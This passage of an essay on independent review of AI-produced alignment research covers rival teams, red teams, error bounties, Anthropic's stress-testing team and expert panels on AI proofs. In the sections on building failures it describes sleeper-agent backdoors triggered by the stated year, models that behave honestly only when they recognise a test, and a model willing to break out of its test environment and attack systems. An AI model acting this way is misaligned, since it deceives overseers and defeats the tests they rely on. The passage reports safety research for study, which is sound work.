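Pulcini traces the dispute behind Team B back to the 1960s. The usual account is that Team B was Ford's attempt to appease opponents of arms control in an election year, and Pulcini accepts that pressure from hard-line Republicans helped persuade him. In 1966 a State Department official suggested that a group of insiders and outsiders reconsider Soviet intentions, but a White House staff member dismissed the idea by comparing it to a 1957 panel that had greatly overestimated Soviet strength. In 1971 a study for President Nixon recommended more competition in interpreting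 the evidence. In 1973 Colby abolished the office that had written the estimates, partly to break its habit of seeking consensus.

So there was a case for a rival assessment apart from the politics of 1976, but many of the people who made that case also wanted particular answers. In 1969, Nixon's defence secretary told Congress that a Soviet missile had, or soon would have, several independently aimed warheads. This claim helped to justify an American missile defence system, but the CIA's estimators refused to confirm it. Pulcini still describes Team B as openly politicised, and thinks its bias is why nobody repeated the experiment.

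An organiser can partly separate the two motives by asking those who want a rival team to agree to its membership, question and method before they know what it will find. People who object mainly to the method should be willing to do this.

### Designing a rival team for an alignment result

In the earlier invented example, the claim is that training which cut a small model's deceptive answers to 4 per cent will also make the company's next large model less deceptive. If the company asked a second team to reassess the logs and data before relying on this claim, its managers would face much the same choices as Bush and the board did.

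People who want the result to hold should not choose the team, and neither should researchers who have already condemned it. Someone with no stake in the answer could list candidates and let each side strike out a few names. The organiser would then ask the candidates for their private estimates and pick people with a range of views. Genuine dissenters are useful on such a team, but if every member holds the same dissenting view, nobody on the team will challenge it.

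A team whose conclusion everyone can predict also tells the reader very little. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the claim is wrong, and then receives a critical report. The odds that the claim is wrong should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a critical report if the claim is wrong) / (chance of a critical report if it is right).

A one-sided team might write a critical report 95 per cent of the time when a claim is wrong and 85 per cent of the time when it is right. If the claim had a 30 per cent chance of being wrong beforehand, a critical report from this team would raise that chance only to 32 per cent. A critical report from a team whose figures were 80 and 20 per cent would raise it to 63 per cent. Particular facts in the one-sided report may still be important, but the reader has to check each one rather than rely on the team's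 overall verdict.

#### The same data, and some new data

Team B had the right to see everything the official analysts saw. The equivalent for the alignment result would be access to the code, the scoring program, the trained models and the records of all training runs, including failures, in a copy that the agents could not edit. Access alone may not be enough, since according to Pulcini, many in the agencies thought that Team B's single, brief look at the raw data left it without a long-term view. The rival team therefore also needs enough time and somebody who can explain how the agents produced the logs. That person should not read the team's draft or argue for the original conclusion.

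Two teams that work from the same data both inherit any fault in it. If the scoring program misses polite lies, for example, both teams will find too few deceptive answers. A rival team may reduce a blind spot in how people interpret the data, but not one in the data itself. The teams of 1976 could not run experiments on the Soviet leadership, but an alignment team usually can run them on its model. Part of the budget should therefore go to new tests that the rival team chooses.

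#### A question that could have either answer

Team B was asked whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more threatening than they looked. Someone can nearly always make such a case, so the team was very unlikely to answer no. A neutral question would have been how likely each of several possible Soviet aims was, and what each implied about the next few years.

Intentions are hard to infer even from good data. In May 1976 the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending without changing its estimate of Soviet weapons. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld explained to Ford that the agencies had underestimated how much the Soviets spent and overestimated how efficient they were. The same figures could make the Soviet Union look more determined or more wasteful. Team B sometimes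 treated missing evidence as a sign of danger too. Garthoff notes that the team found the lack of any intelligence about a new Soviet method of detecting submarines ominous rather than reassuring.

People looking for scheming may reason in the same way, because a model that passes every test might be honest or might be hiding something. The rival team should therefore say in advance which results would make it less worried. It should also make some forecasts that an experiment can check within days. For instance, each team could state the probability that five new training runs will average less than 8 per cent deceptive answers when the test questions arrive as ordinary messages. Suppose the original team says 80 per cent, the rival says 30 per cent, and the average is below 8. Under a standard penalty, the squared distance from the truth, the original team scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the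 rival scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. One such result may be luck, but twenty would give some idea of whose judgement to trust on questions that no experiment can settle.

#### One rival or two

In his letter to Ford, Anderson had suggested a more balanced exercise, in which the agencies would make their best case that the country faced a serious problem and their best case that it did not. In 1976 only the first case got its own panel. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C" that might have foreseen a weakening Soviet Union.

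For the alignment result, one rival team could argue that the training will fail in a larger model, while another argues that it works and that the company is being too cautious. A reader could then see which case needed the more doubtful assumptions. Two rival teams cost about twice as much as one, but a single mixed team could write both cases for less. A lone sceptical team can also be justified, as Moynihan argued, if the organiser has good reason to think the original work leans one way, as a company's research on its own models well might. Its report is then a list of possible faults to investigate and can't be averaged with the original result as a second estimate.

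#### Who compares the reports

The 1976 rules required the agency heads to discuss both sides' work, although the estimate being challenged was their own. They were not to reach a consensus, which preserved the disagreement, but nobody had the job of judging which side had the better evidence on each point. Many people instead learned of the result from incomplete newspaper reports.

The organiser of an alignment review should name a neutral arbiter before either team begins. The arbiter would list where the reports differ and work out whether each difference comes from the data, an assumption or a calculation. Recalculation will settle some differences, and new experiments will settle others. The rest should go to the decision-maker as open disagreements, with both teams' reasons. Giving all readers both reports at the same time, with each team's comments on the other, would make it harder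 for anyone to circulate only the report they preferred.

The arbiter also has to make sure that the original result gets a competent defence. The agencies' junior analysts at least knew their own subject. When AI agents have done the research, the people responsible for it may never have examined most of the runs, and a well-prepared rival team could embarrass them even if the result is sound. Giving them a few days to question the agents, check the logs and reply in writing would be fairer than a live debate.

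## Hiring a red team or keeping a permanent one

Unlike a rival team, a red team doesn't have to write its own assessment, so a handful of people can attack a paper in a few weeks. An organiser can hire them for a single paper, offer a standing reward for finding errors, or employ a team permanently. These arrangements differ in cost, what the critics can see, why they would do the work, and how many serious errors they find.

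### Five critics for one paper

*The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes an experiment in hiring a red team. In the spring of 2020, the psychologist Nicholas Coles and three co-authors volunteered a finished study that they were about to submit to a journal. The organisers advertised for reviewers on social media and a statistics blog, and 22 people volunteered. They randomly chose five to fill five roles: a specialist in emotion research, an expert on study design, a statistician, someone skilled at rerunning other people's analyses, and a wildcard. Each got $200, three weeks, and full access to the data, code and materials, with instructions to look for errors in any part of the project. The organisers also promised a donation to charity for every new critical error.

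Another psychologist, Ruben Arslan, was the arbiter who decided which errors were critical. In *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team*, Arslan explains that a colleague picked him partly because he had been sceptical of that colleague's research plans at a conference. Such an arbiter is unlikely to dismiss objections as a favour to the authors, though he might uphold them too readily.

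The five critics submitted 107 reports. Arslan read them alongside the authors' replies and found 18 separate critical issues, five of them major. Two of the major issues were limitations, previously unknown to the authors, of a key manipulation (what the experimenters did to influence participants). The other three were a poorly designed and described sample-size calculation, a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplementary material, and missing information about the sample. The minor issues were problems rerunning the code and unclear descriptions of the procedure.

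Coles and his co-authors postponed submission and began a new study to deal with some of the problems. Lakens and Tiokhin think the original study would have been substantially better if someone had pointed them out before it ran. An AI agent can often repeat an experiment within hours, so late criticism wastes less work than it does in psychology, unless other agents have already built on the result.

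The red team cost $1,660 ($1,000 in stipends and $660 in donations), or about $330 for each major error, not counting Arslan's and the authors' time. That is cheap by the standards of automated research, since hiring a red team on the same terms would have added less than a tenth to the $18,000 that Wen's agents cost.

Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that "it can be done." The exercise had no comparison group of ordinary referees, so nobody can tell whether the critics found more than referees would have, or whether the money, the instructions or the access to the data made the difference. The researchers under review had also volunteered, and those who had not might have contested far more of the 107 reports.

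### A bounty that stays open

Arslan had earlier promised to pay anyone who found programming errors in his own work, and had received only small submissions. He noticed that the organisers of the Red Team Challenge would know how many people had looked for errors, whereas he probably heard only from people who found some. If nobody claims an open bounty, the code may be correct, or nobody may have read it.

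The ERROR project, which the psychologist Malte Elson of the University of Bern and two colleagues launched in February 2024, avoids this by assigning a reviewer to each paper. In Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024), Elson illustrates the need for the project with a major error that was found by chance. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that helped to promote austerity policies in Europe. Three years later a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce it for a class assignment and found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. This and two other errors made the conclusions look stronger than they were, although Reinhart and Rogoff maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

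ERROR pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a highly cited psychology paper for mistakes in its code, statistics and citations. The reviewer also gets a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, which is larger for more serious errors. Authors get 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. A grant of 250,000 francs (about $289,000) has to cover 100 reviews over four years, an average of 2,500 francs each. After the fees, 1,000 to 1,250 francs per paper remain for bonuses, so the money would run out early if most papers had serious errors.

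The authors' second payment gives them a reason to argue that an error is minor. The 250 francs will tempt few people, but a manager whose research supports the release of a new model has a much bigger reason to play down an error.

The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* describes the first completed review. Russell Poldrack of Stanford checked a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, concentrating on its survey of earlier studies. Poldrack found a coding mistake in one figure, overlooked studies and wrongly copied numbers, none of which affected the results. But he had checked only a tenth of the surveyed studies. When Wessel had trainees recheck all of them, they found more mistakes and introduced new ones. Wessel calculated a 52 per cent chance that he and a trainee had made the same error and never caught it.

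Poldrack found the work totally different from refereeing because he was checking whether Wessel had done things correctly, rather than picking apart the design or interpretation. ERROR is therefore mainly a model for catching faults in code and calculation. The critics in the Red Team Challenge, who looked for errors of every kind, found flaws in the experiment's design. Those flaws are closer to the wrong inferences that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

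Elson's team needs the authors' permission, since only they can supply the data and code. By August 2024, it had permission for just 17 of the 134 papers it had selected. Few of the other authors replied, and some of those who did had lost their data or could not legally share them. The authors who agreed have probably kept better records than most, so their papers may contain fewer errors. An AI developer that owns its agents' code and logs does not have this problem with its own research.

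Reviewers for a red team have been hard to find. They need strong technical skills and no ties to the authors, and those who qualify are often doctoral students or postdocs, who may damage their careers by criticising established researchers. Science (2026) reported in April that a project that pays scientists to spot errors had found cash was not enough to recruit them, and was now promising a publication as well.

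That may attract junior researchers, but publication can create a conflict of interest. Lakens and Tiokhin decided against making their critics co-authors because a critic who was too severe might make the final paper unpublishable. Publishing the critic's own report would avoid this, though reporting a serious error would probably help a career more than reporting that everything was fine.

The shortage would be much worse for AI-produced research. ERROR planned 25 reviews a year, while the automated system that Tang and colleagues describe wrote 166 papers. Reviewing them all at ERROR's average budget would cost about 415,000 francs, which a large AI company could easily pay, but the reviews would take more than six years at ERROR's planned pace. Poldrack thought error hunts before publication might be feasible if scientists submitted a tenth as many papers, but AI agents are likely to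 submit many more.

An organiser will therefore probably have to sample. Suppose reviewers check 20 papers drawn at random from 400 and find no serious errors. If they never miss a serious error, the organiser can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 14 per cent of the 400 papers have one. If they catch only half of the papers with serious errors, the limit rises to about 28 per cent, or some 110 papers. A random sample can show whether serious errors are common in a collection, but it cannot establish that a particular paper is sound, so the few papers on which a release decision depends need to be reviewed individually.

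### Paying for errors without buying trivia

Paying people for each error encourages them to report many small ones. The organisers of the Red Team Challenge at first planned to donate $100 for every critical problem, up to $2,000, and the 18 issues would have earned $1,800. Arslan instead graded the issues by severity. An issue that might invalidate the study's inferences earned $100, a minor problem with rerunning the code $20, and one that the authors could easily fix $10. The five major issues earned $500 of the $660 total.

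Grading may not be enough by itself, because serious errors usually take longer to find. Suppose a reviewer can find a $10 error every ten minutes, while searching for a $100 error takes five hours and succeeds half the time. The reviewer would then earn $60 an hour from small errors and, on average, $10 an hour from large ones. The reward for a large error would have to rise to $600 for the two to pay equally well.

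The Challenge largely avoided this problem by paying a fixed fee and giving the bonuses to charity. Members of the team said in interviews that the donations were not a strong motivator and that they were happy to find errors for decent pay. A fixed fee also removes a reason to invent faults in a sound paper. However, one reader who commented on *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team* thought that a fee of $200 might put off experts who would have helped for nothing, because they would compare it with their consulting rates. Another calculated that $3,000, the most the Challenge could have cost, would buy 15 hours from a highly qualified person at $200 an hour.

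The grades also have to fit the decision the review informs. Arslan's top grade covered both an unknown limitation of the central manipulation and a misreported test in the supplementary material, which don't seem equally serious. In a review of alignment research, the organiser could reserve the top grade for errors that would change what the developer does. In the earlier invented example, proof that the model had recognised the test would earn much more than a slip that raised the rate of deceptive answers from 4 to 5 per cent.

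Graders may also reject reports of real errors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the company's checks on training environments, the tasks on which a model practises. Automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the flaws stayed in training longer than they should have. An organiser could guard against this by having a second person recheck a random sample of rejected reports.

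### A permanent team at Anthropic

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger announced in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that he had started leading a permanent team at the company, at first with two colleagues. The team's job was to attack the company's own methods for aligning and testing its models, and to show by experiment how those methods could fail. It would check whether the company's routine tests for dangerous abilities, and the safety measures they trigger, were good enough, but would not run those tests itself. Hubinger wrote that finding nothing extremely dangerous after a serious and sceptical effort would be some reassurance but no guarantee.

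The team also reviews the company's own safety reports. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) calls this a "second line of defense" behind the people who run the evaluations and build the safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy at the time required feedback from internal teams before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made final decisions about a model, and Hubinger's team was responsible for that review. For the release of Claude 3, it wrote a report for the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial interest in the company that acts as a check on it. In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger describes the work as "looking for holes" in the company's case that it is complying with its policy.

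In 2025 the team examined a larger document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the stress-testing team had all the information the report's authors had, and checked their facts. METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, wrote a second review.

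Both reviews accepted the overall level of risk but questioned parts of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues write that the exercise led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage might happen. It also supported changes in training meant to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern, and they published the report without waiting for agreement.

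The team was still active in April 2026, when Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) listed it among the reviewers who would see the passages withheld from the public and comment on whether the company was right to withhold them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires comprehensive internal feedback on every risk report but does not name a team to provide it, so the company could assign the review to someone else without changing the policy.

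### Building a failure instead of describing one

In much of its research, the team deliberately builds models that misbehave. Hubinger calls them model organisms, by analogy with the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments.

A critic of the invented honesty result could write that the model may have recognised the test. The people responsible for the research could reply that this seems unlikely, and the dispute would be a matter of judgement. A red team could instead train a model to answer honestly when a question looks like part of a test and to deceive people otherwise. It would then apply the agent's honesty training to that model and run the same hidden test. If the model also scored 4 per cent but still deceived people elsewhere, the test could not distinguish an honest model from one that recognises tests.

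Hubinger and colleagues did something similar in *Sleeper Agents*, the team's first large project. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through standard safety training in which the year was always 2023. Hubinger told AXRP that about half of the people he discusses this with think such training obviously could not affect what a model does when the prompt says 2024, and the other half think it obviously would. Neither group was right, and argument alone would probably not have settled the question. The result depended mainly on model size. The bad behaviour persisted in the largest models and was easy to remove from the smallest.

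But a deliberately built failure shows what could happen, not how likely it is. Hubinger says that *Sleeper Agents* mainly studied what follows if a model turns out to be deceptive, not how often training makes one deceptive. A built failure is more informative if it has a realistic cause. In August 2026, Anthropic described a model it had trained on 80 of its own flawed environments, which earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its isolated test environment and attack other systems. None of Anthropic's released models that the company tested behaved as badly. This supports the company's explanation that rewarding models for cheating can make them more dangerous in other ways, but it does not prove that cheating caused the real break-ins the company was investigating.

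A failed attempt to build a counterexample is weaker evidence than a successful one. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that small changes to its normal training had not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. But it had tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 models, and had limited confidence that the finding would hold for the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

Building a counterexample also takes computing power, access to models and a lot of skilled work, so five people with $200 each could not normally do it. A specially trained model cannot show some errors, such as an agent leaving half of its runs out of a paper or ten papers resting on the same assumption. To show those errors, someone has to read the records and write a critique.

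### Access against independence

Employees can usually see more than outsiders, but a company can choose to make the gap fairly small. For the 2025 report, METR received an unredacted copy, sample data from earlier alignment tests and a draft of the stress-testing team's review (METR, 2025). In February 2026, METR saw the team's draft review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). The drafts probably saved METR time, but they made the two reviews less independent.

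An outsider may also catch simple mistakes that insiders missed. When METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic report from February, it found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey question as a negative one. Finding this required only checking the summary against the responses, with no special knowledge of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers contain the argument against relying on employees. Under these rules, a reviewing team should not owe all of its income and standing to Anthropic and companies like it, and it must have no financial stake in Anthropic. An internal team could hardly meet that standard, and even honest members may share their colleagues' blind spots.

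Their objections also reach the board and the trust, which oversee the company, rather late. Under the July policy, the chief executive and the responsible officer read the internal feedback and decide whether to approve a risk report. The board and the trust usually receive the feedback only after that decision. However, they must themselves approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

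The policy does protect critics. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, the company promises to shield them from retaliation, and at least 200 employees see each final report in full. These rules help someone who has found a problem and is afraid to raise it, but not a team that has overlooked it.

Outside review could help there. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to request such a review and to veto the choice of reviewers. But according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trust had not requested one for the August risk report.

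| | Red Team Challenge | ERROR | Anthropic's stress-testing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,660 for one paper | About 2,500 francs budgeted per paper | Salaries and computing, all year |
| Access | Everything from one study | Whatever willing authors can share | Internal evidence and models |
| Incentive | Fixed fee, with donations for errors | Fee, bonus and the promise of a publication | A job whose purpose is to find faults |
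| Known yield | 5 major and 13 minor issues | Minor errors in the first review | Built failures and revised safety reports |

The yields are hard to compare because the critics were looking for different things in different kinds of work. But cost and access give a developer that produces a lot of alignment research good reason to keep a permanent team, which can build counterexamples and already knows the systems. The developer could then hire outsiders for the results that matter most.

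The developer can also use the outsiders to test the team. Anthropic plans something similar for jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. It wants its internal red-teamers to become better at finding them than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. For research, a developer could give the same paper, with planted errors, to its permanent team and to five outsiders hired for three weeks. If the outsiders repeatedly found serious errors that the team missed, the developer would have a reason to change who is on the team, even if the team found more errors overall.

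## Recruiting reviewers from other fields

A developer may hire alignment researchers from a university to test its own team. They are independent of the company and so have less reason to please it, but a panel made up only of such researchers will probably overlook many of the same errors as the company's staff, because both groups have read the same papers.

A method specialist, such as a statistician who has never worked on alignment, can check one part of the work thoroughly without following the rest. A psychologist who designs personality tests comes from a more distant field and may not know the methods or the vocabulary. But the psychologist has spent a career on a similar problem, which is that a test can fail to measure the trait it is named after.

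Medical journals have run randomised trials with method specialists as reviewers, and a university has run an experiment with evaluators whose expertise was closer to or further from the work they judged. None of these studies involved alignment research or counted the errors that reviewers found.

### Statisticians at a medical journal

The clearest benefit from a method specialist appeared at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) took 129 manuscripts that the journal had selected for review in 2004 and 2005 and randomly divided them into four groups. Two clinical reviewers, who knew the medical subject, read every manuscript. The first group had no further help, the second also had a statistician as a reviewer, the third had a checklist for the clinical reviewers of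 what such a paper should report, and the fourth had both the statistician and the checklist.

Two raters scored each manuscript before and after review without knowing which group it was in. They rated 36 items from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 36 to 180. The 115 manuscripts in the main analysis averaged 84.5 before review. Scores rose by 4.5 and 4.7 points in the two groups without a statistician, and by 9.1 and 11.3 in the two with one. Cobo and colleagues estimate that the statistician added 5.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). That is small on a 144-point range, but it roughly doubled the improvement from review. The checklist added 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

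The statisticians produced significant gains on ten of the 36 items. The largest, of about half a point each, were in quantitative methods and clear reporting, followed by study design and the reporting of multiple measures. None of the five items on a paper's discussion section, such as whether the authors admit limitations and how far they generalise, improved significantly. If the same pattern holds for alignment research, a statistician might stop a team from presenting the best of 150 noisy scores as typical, but might not question whether results from a small model apply to a large one.

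The trial can't separate the effect of adding a statistician from that of adding a third reviewer, because manuscripts in the other groups had only two reviewers. Another clinician might have added a few points too. Cobo, one of the two raters, is also a statistician and may have valued the changes that statisticians ask for. But the raters could not reliably tell which papers a statistician had seen. When they guessed, they were right in 61 per cent of 79 cases, which is not clearly better than chance.

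Of the 39 statistical reviewers, 18 had degrees in medicine, biology or psychology, so many were not complete outsiders to medicine. An organiser may similarly find a suitable method specialist who already knows something about AI research and would need less explanation.

In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues looked for every randomised trial of ways to improve biomedical peer review. They found 22, of which only two had added a statistician. The earlier, smaller trial randomised 82 manuscripts but analysed only 43. Pooling the two, they estimate that adding a statistician improves the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). If scores follow a bell curve, an average paper reviewed with a statistician would be better than about 72 per cent of papers reviewed without one.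 But both trials took place at the same journal, and the interval allows for a much smaller benefit.

The scale also measures how well a paper describes the research rather than how good the research is, as Bruce and colleagues point out. A paper can gain points by admitting that its sample was too small. Clear reporting helps later readers find errors, but the trials don't show that the statisticians found more errors themselves.

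### Librarians and literature searches

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, so a poor literature search can bias its conclusion. Librarians usually know more about searching than the medical researchers who write these reviews. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types by involving librarians and information specialists as methodological peer reviewers* (Rethlefsen et al., 2025) tested whether librarians' advice would help. The study randomised 400 manuscripts submitted to three BMJ group journals. All of them had the usual reviewers, and for half of them the journals also invited a librarian or information specialist.

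The revised manuscripts in the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they reported their searches or in the risk that the searches were biased. But the journals rejected 98 manuscripts for which they had invited a librarian, compared with 70 in the other group.

It's hard to say whether those extra rejections were a success. If editors had mainly rejected papers whose bad searches the librarians exposed, the remaining papers should have had better searches on average, even if no author changed anything. The researchers saw no such difference, but with only 166 revised manuscripts to compare, they could have missed a modest one. Adding a reviewer of any kind might also lead to more rejections, because editors would have more complaints to read. The trial measured the effect of inviting a librarian, so it probably understates the effect of getting a librarian's report.

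A company reviewing its own agents' research should be wary of a similar result. Managers might abandon a project because of an outsider's objections without anyone learning whether the objections were right. The agents could then repeat the project's errors in their next paper.

### Evaluators near to the work and far from it

Librarians and statisticians judge the part of a paper they know best, but Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied evaluators who judged whole proposals at varying distances from their own expertise. They ran a grant competition for medical research at a leading university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They measured distance by comparing the standard subject terms for each proposal with those for the evaluator's own publications. They counted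 a proposal as novel if it combined terms that had rarely or never appeared together in the published literature.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, so outsiders were more lenient, contrary to the common fear that people dismiss work they don't understand. Evaluators also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues think more distant evaluators probably gave higher scores because people judge new ideas through the limited knowledge they happen to have. A specialist may recall six ways a similar project failed, while a more distant evaluator recalls none and gives a higher score. If distance had merely made judgements less reliable, the scores would have been more scattered but the average would not have moved. The pattern also didn't fit specialists marking down rivals out of self-interest.

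That could mean outsiders miss real faults, or specialists give too much weight to familiar ones. We can't tell which from the scores, because nobody had an independent measure of how good each proposal was. The evaluators were also judging proposals, which have no results to check. Even the most distant evaluators were far from complete outsiders, since they were all assessing medical research.

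Still, the experiment gives an organiser two reasons for caution. First, an outsider's approval of a whole paper probably means less than a specialist's. If an outsider usually gives papers 7 out of 10 and a specialist usually gives them 5, a 6 is a criticism when it comes from the outsider but praise when it comes from the specialist. Second, AI agents sometimes use methods that no human researcher would have chosen, and reviewers may mark down a working method because it is strange, or pass a flawed one because it is familiar.

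These results and the trial of librarians suggest asking outside reviewers about their own subject rather than for an overall verdict. If a statistician gives an alignment paper 8 out of 10, most of that score is for things the statistician can't judge.

### What people judged after a computer had checked the proof

In the autumn of 2026, several panels of experts examined results that AI had produced in mathematics, physics and cryptography. A computer had already checked many of the proofs, an advantage that reviewers of alignment research seldom have.

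Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, in which a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code and declared full confidence in the proof a day later. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others, and few panels of human reviewers are as independent of one another.

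But Lean checks only whether a theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions it is given. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) warns that a formal proof can pass even if it establishes less than its author intended or rests on an assumption that nothing satisfies. For instance, a proof that every AI model with ten listed properties is honest would be valid but useless if no possible model has all ten.

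*The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) notes that Lean also cannot confirm that a formal proof matches the one in the accompanying paper. Such a mismatch arose with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A month after its release, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who read the paper to learn why the theorem was true would have been studying an argument that Lean had never checked.

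#### Five physicists and a million lines of code

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists, led by David Gross, examined the work. A computer had already verified that the proof was valid, so they concentrated on whether the definitions were standard in physics and mathematics and whether the formal proof matched the written one. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the code was about a million lines long and the written proof 1,147 pages, which the members did not claim to understand fully. On 10 November, they said they were satisfied.

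Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." At first it wasn't quite, because the formal theorem OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Noticing the problem required knowing what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, so a specialist in formal proofs could have read every line without seeing anything wrong.

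Even specialists disagreed about what the result achieved. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the million-dollar prize problem excludes weak existence proofs like this one unless they also establish further properties of the theory. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote that description, sat on the committee. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit also objected to OpenAI's description of another of its constructions as a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. The construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. Checking a proof can't settle either dispute, because both are about whether the mathematics fits the description it was given.

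#### Credit

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof. According to Mint, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Scientific American reports a similar complaint from a mathematician named Miller, who says that an OpenAI paper on packing balls in high-dimensional space relies on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016 but presents it as new. OpenAI set up expert groups to examine its October results in physics and computer science and made them responsible for ensuring that earlier researchers got credit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

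Credit matters even to someone who only wants to know whether a result is true. A reviewer who knows where an argument came from can also tell which other results depend on it, which helps to prevent failures that arise when results are combined.

The same release programme also produced an ordinary sign error. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them a day later because of the error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The 0.4 per cent withdrawn can't be treated as an error rate, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts closely in a day.

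#### What a valid attack means for a bank

In November, Anthropic gave several cryptographers a set of results about lattice cryptography, which underlies many systems designed to withstand quantum computers. The most important was a new quantum attack. Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its view of what the results meant for people who use such systems. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes CIRG as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers.

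CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not threaten the current US standards in practice. It would need vastly more computation to break them than older attacks would, and even those are far out of reach. The attack matters because the systems' security would grow much more slowly than experts had believed if someone scaled them up. CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to keep adopting the standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and design their systems so that they can replace one scheme quickly.

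To give this advice, the group had to compare the new risk with the danger of staying on older systems, and guess how fast other researchers would make progress. It could not have derived any of the advice from a theorem about the attack's running time. Deciding whether to release an AI model requires the same kind of judgement, except that the reviewers usually have no theorem to start from.

Without a formal proof, checking a result can take longer than producing it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude took about a week to develop the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

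#### Inside the subject, outside the company

The members of both panels worked outside the companies but had spent their careers on the subject. Choosing specialists was probably right for these questions, because physicists largely agree on what Yang–Mills theory is, and somebody had to compare a formal definition with that shared understanding.

Alignment researchers have no such agreement about honesty. A company can rerun an agent's code and confirm that the scoring program labels 4 per cent of answers deceptive, which is the closest most alignment research comes to a proof check. It is still an open question whether those labels capture what people mean by deception, and psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have all thought about that for longer than alignment researchers have. Subject specialists should still sit on the panel, but their advantage over outsiders is smaller than that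 of Gross's committee.

A developer that shows an alignment result only to a chosen panel also loses the help of people it would never have thought to invite. The committee kept the written proof private for about a month while it worked, although OpenAI had already announced the result. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* records that OpenAI's own mathematics advisers called for immediate release. Douglas and colleagues still think a short hold before release is worthwhile, but concede that the group applying such a policy should not be the one to set it. Within hours after they published the Lean code, other groups began using AI agents to write explanations of it.

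### Matching disciplines to errors

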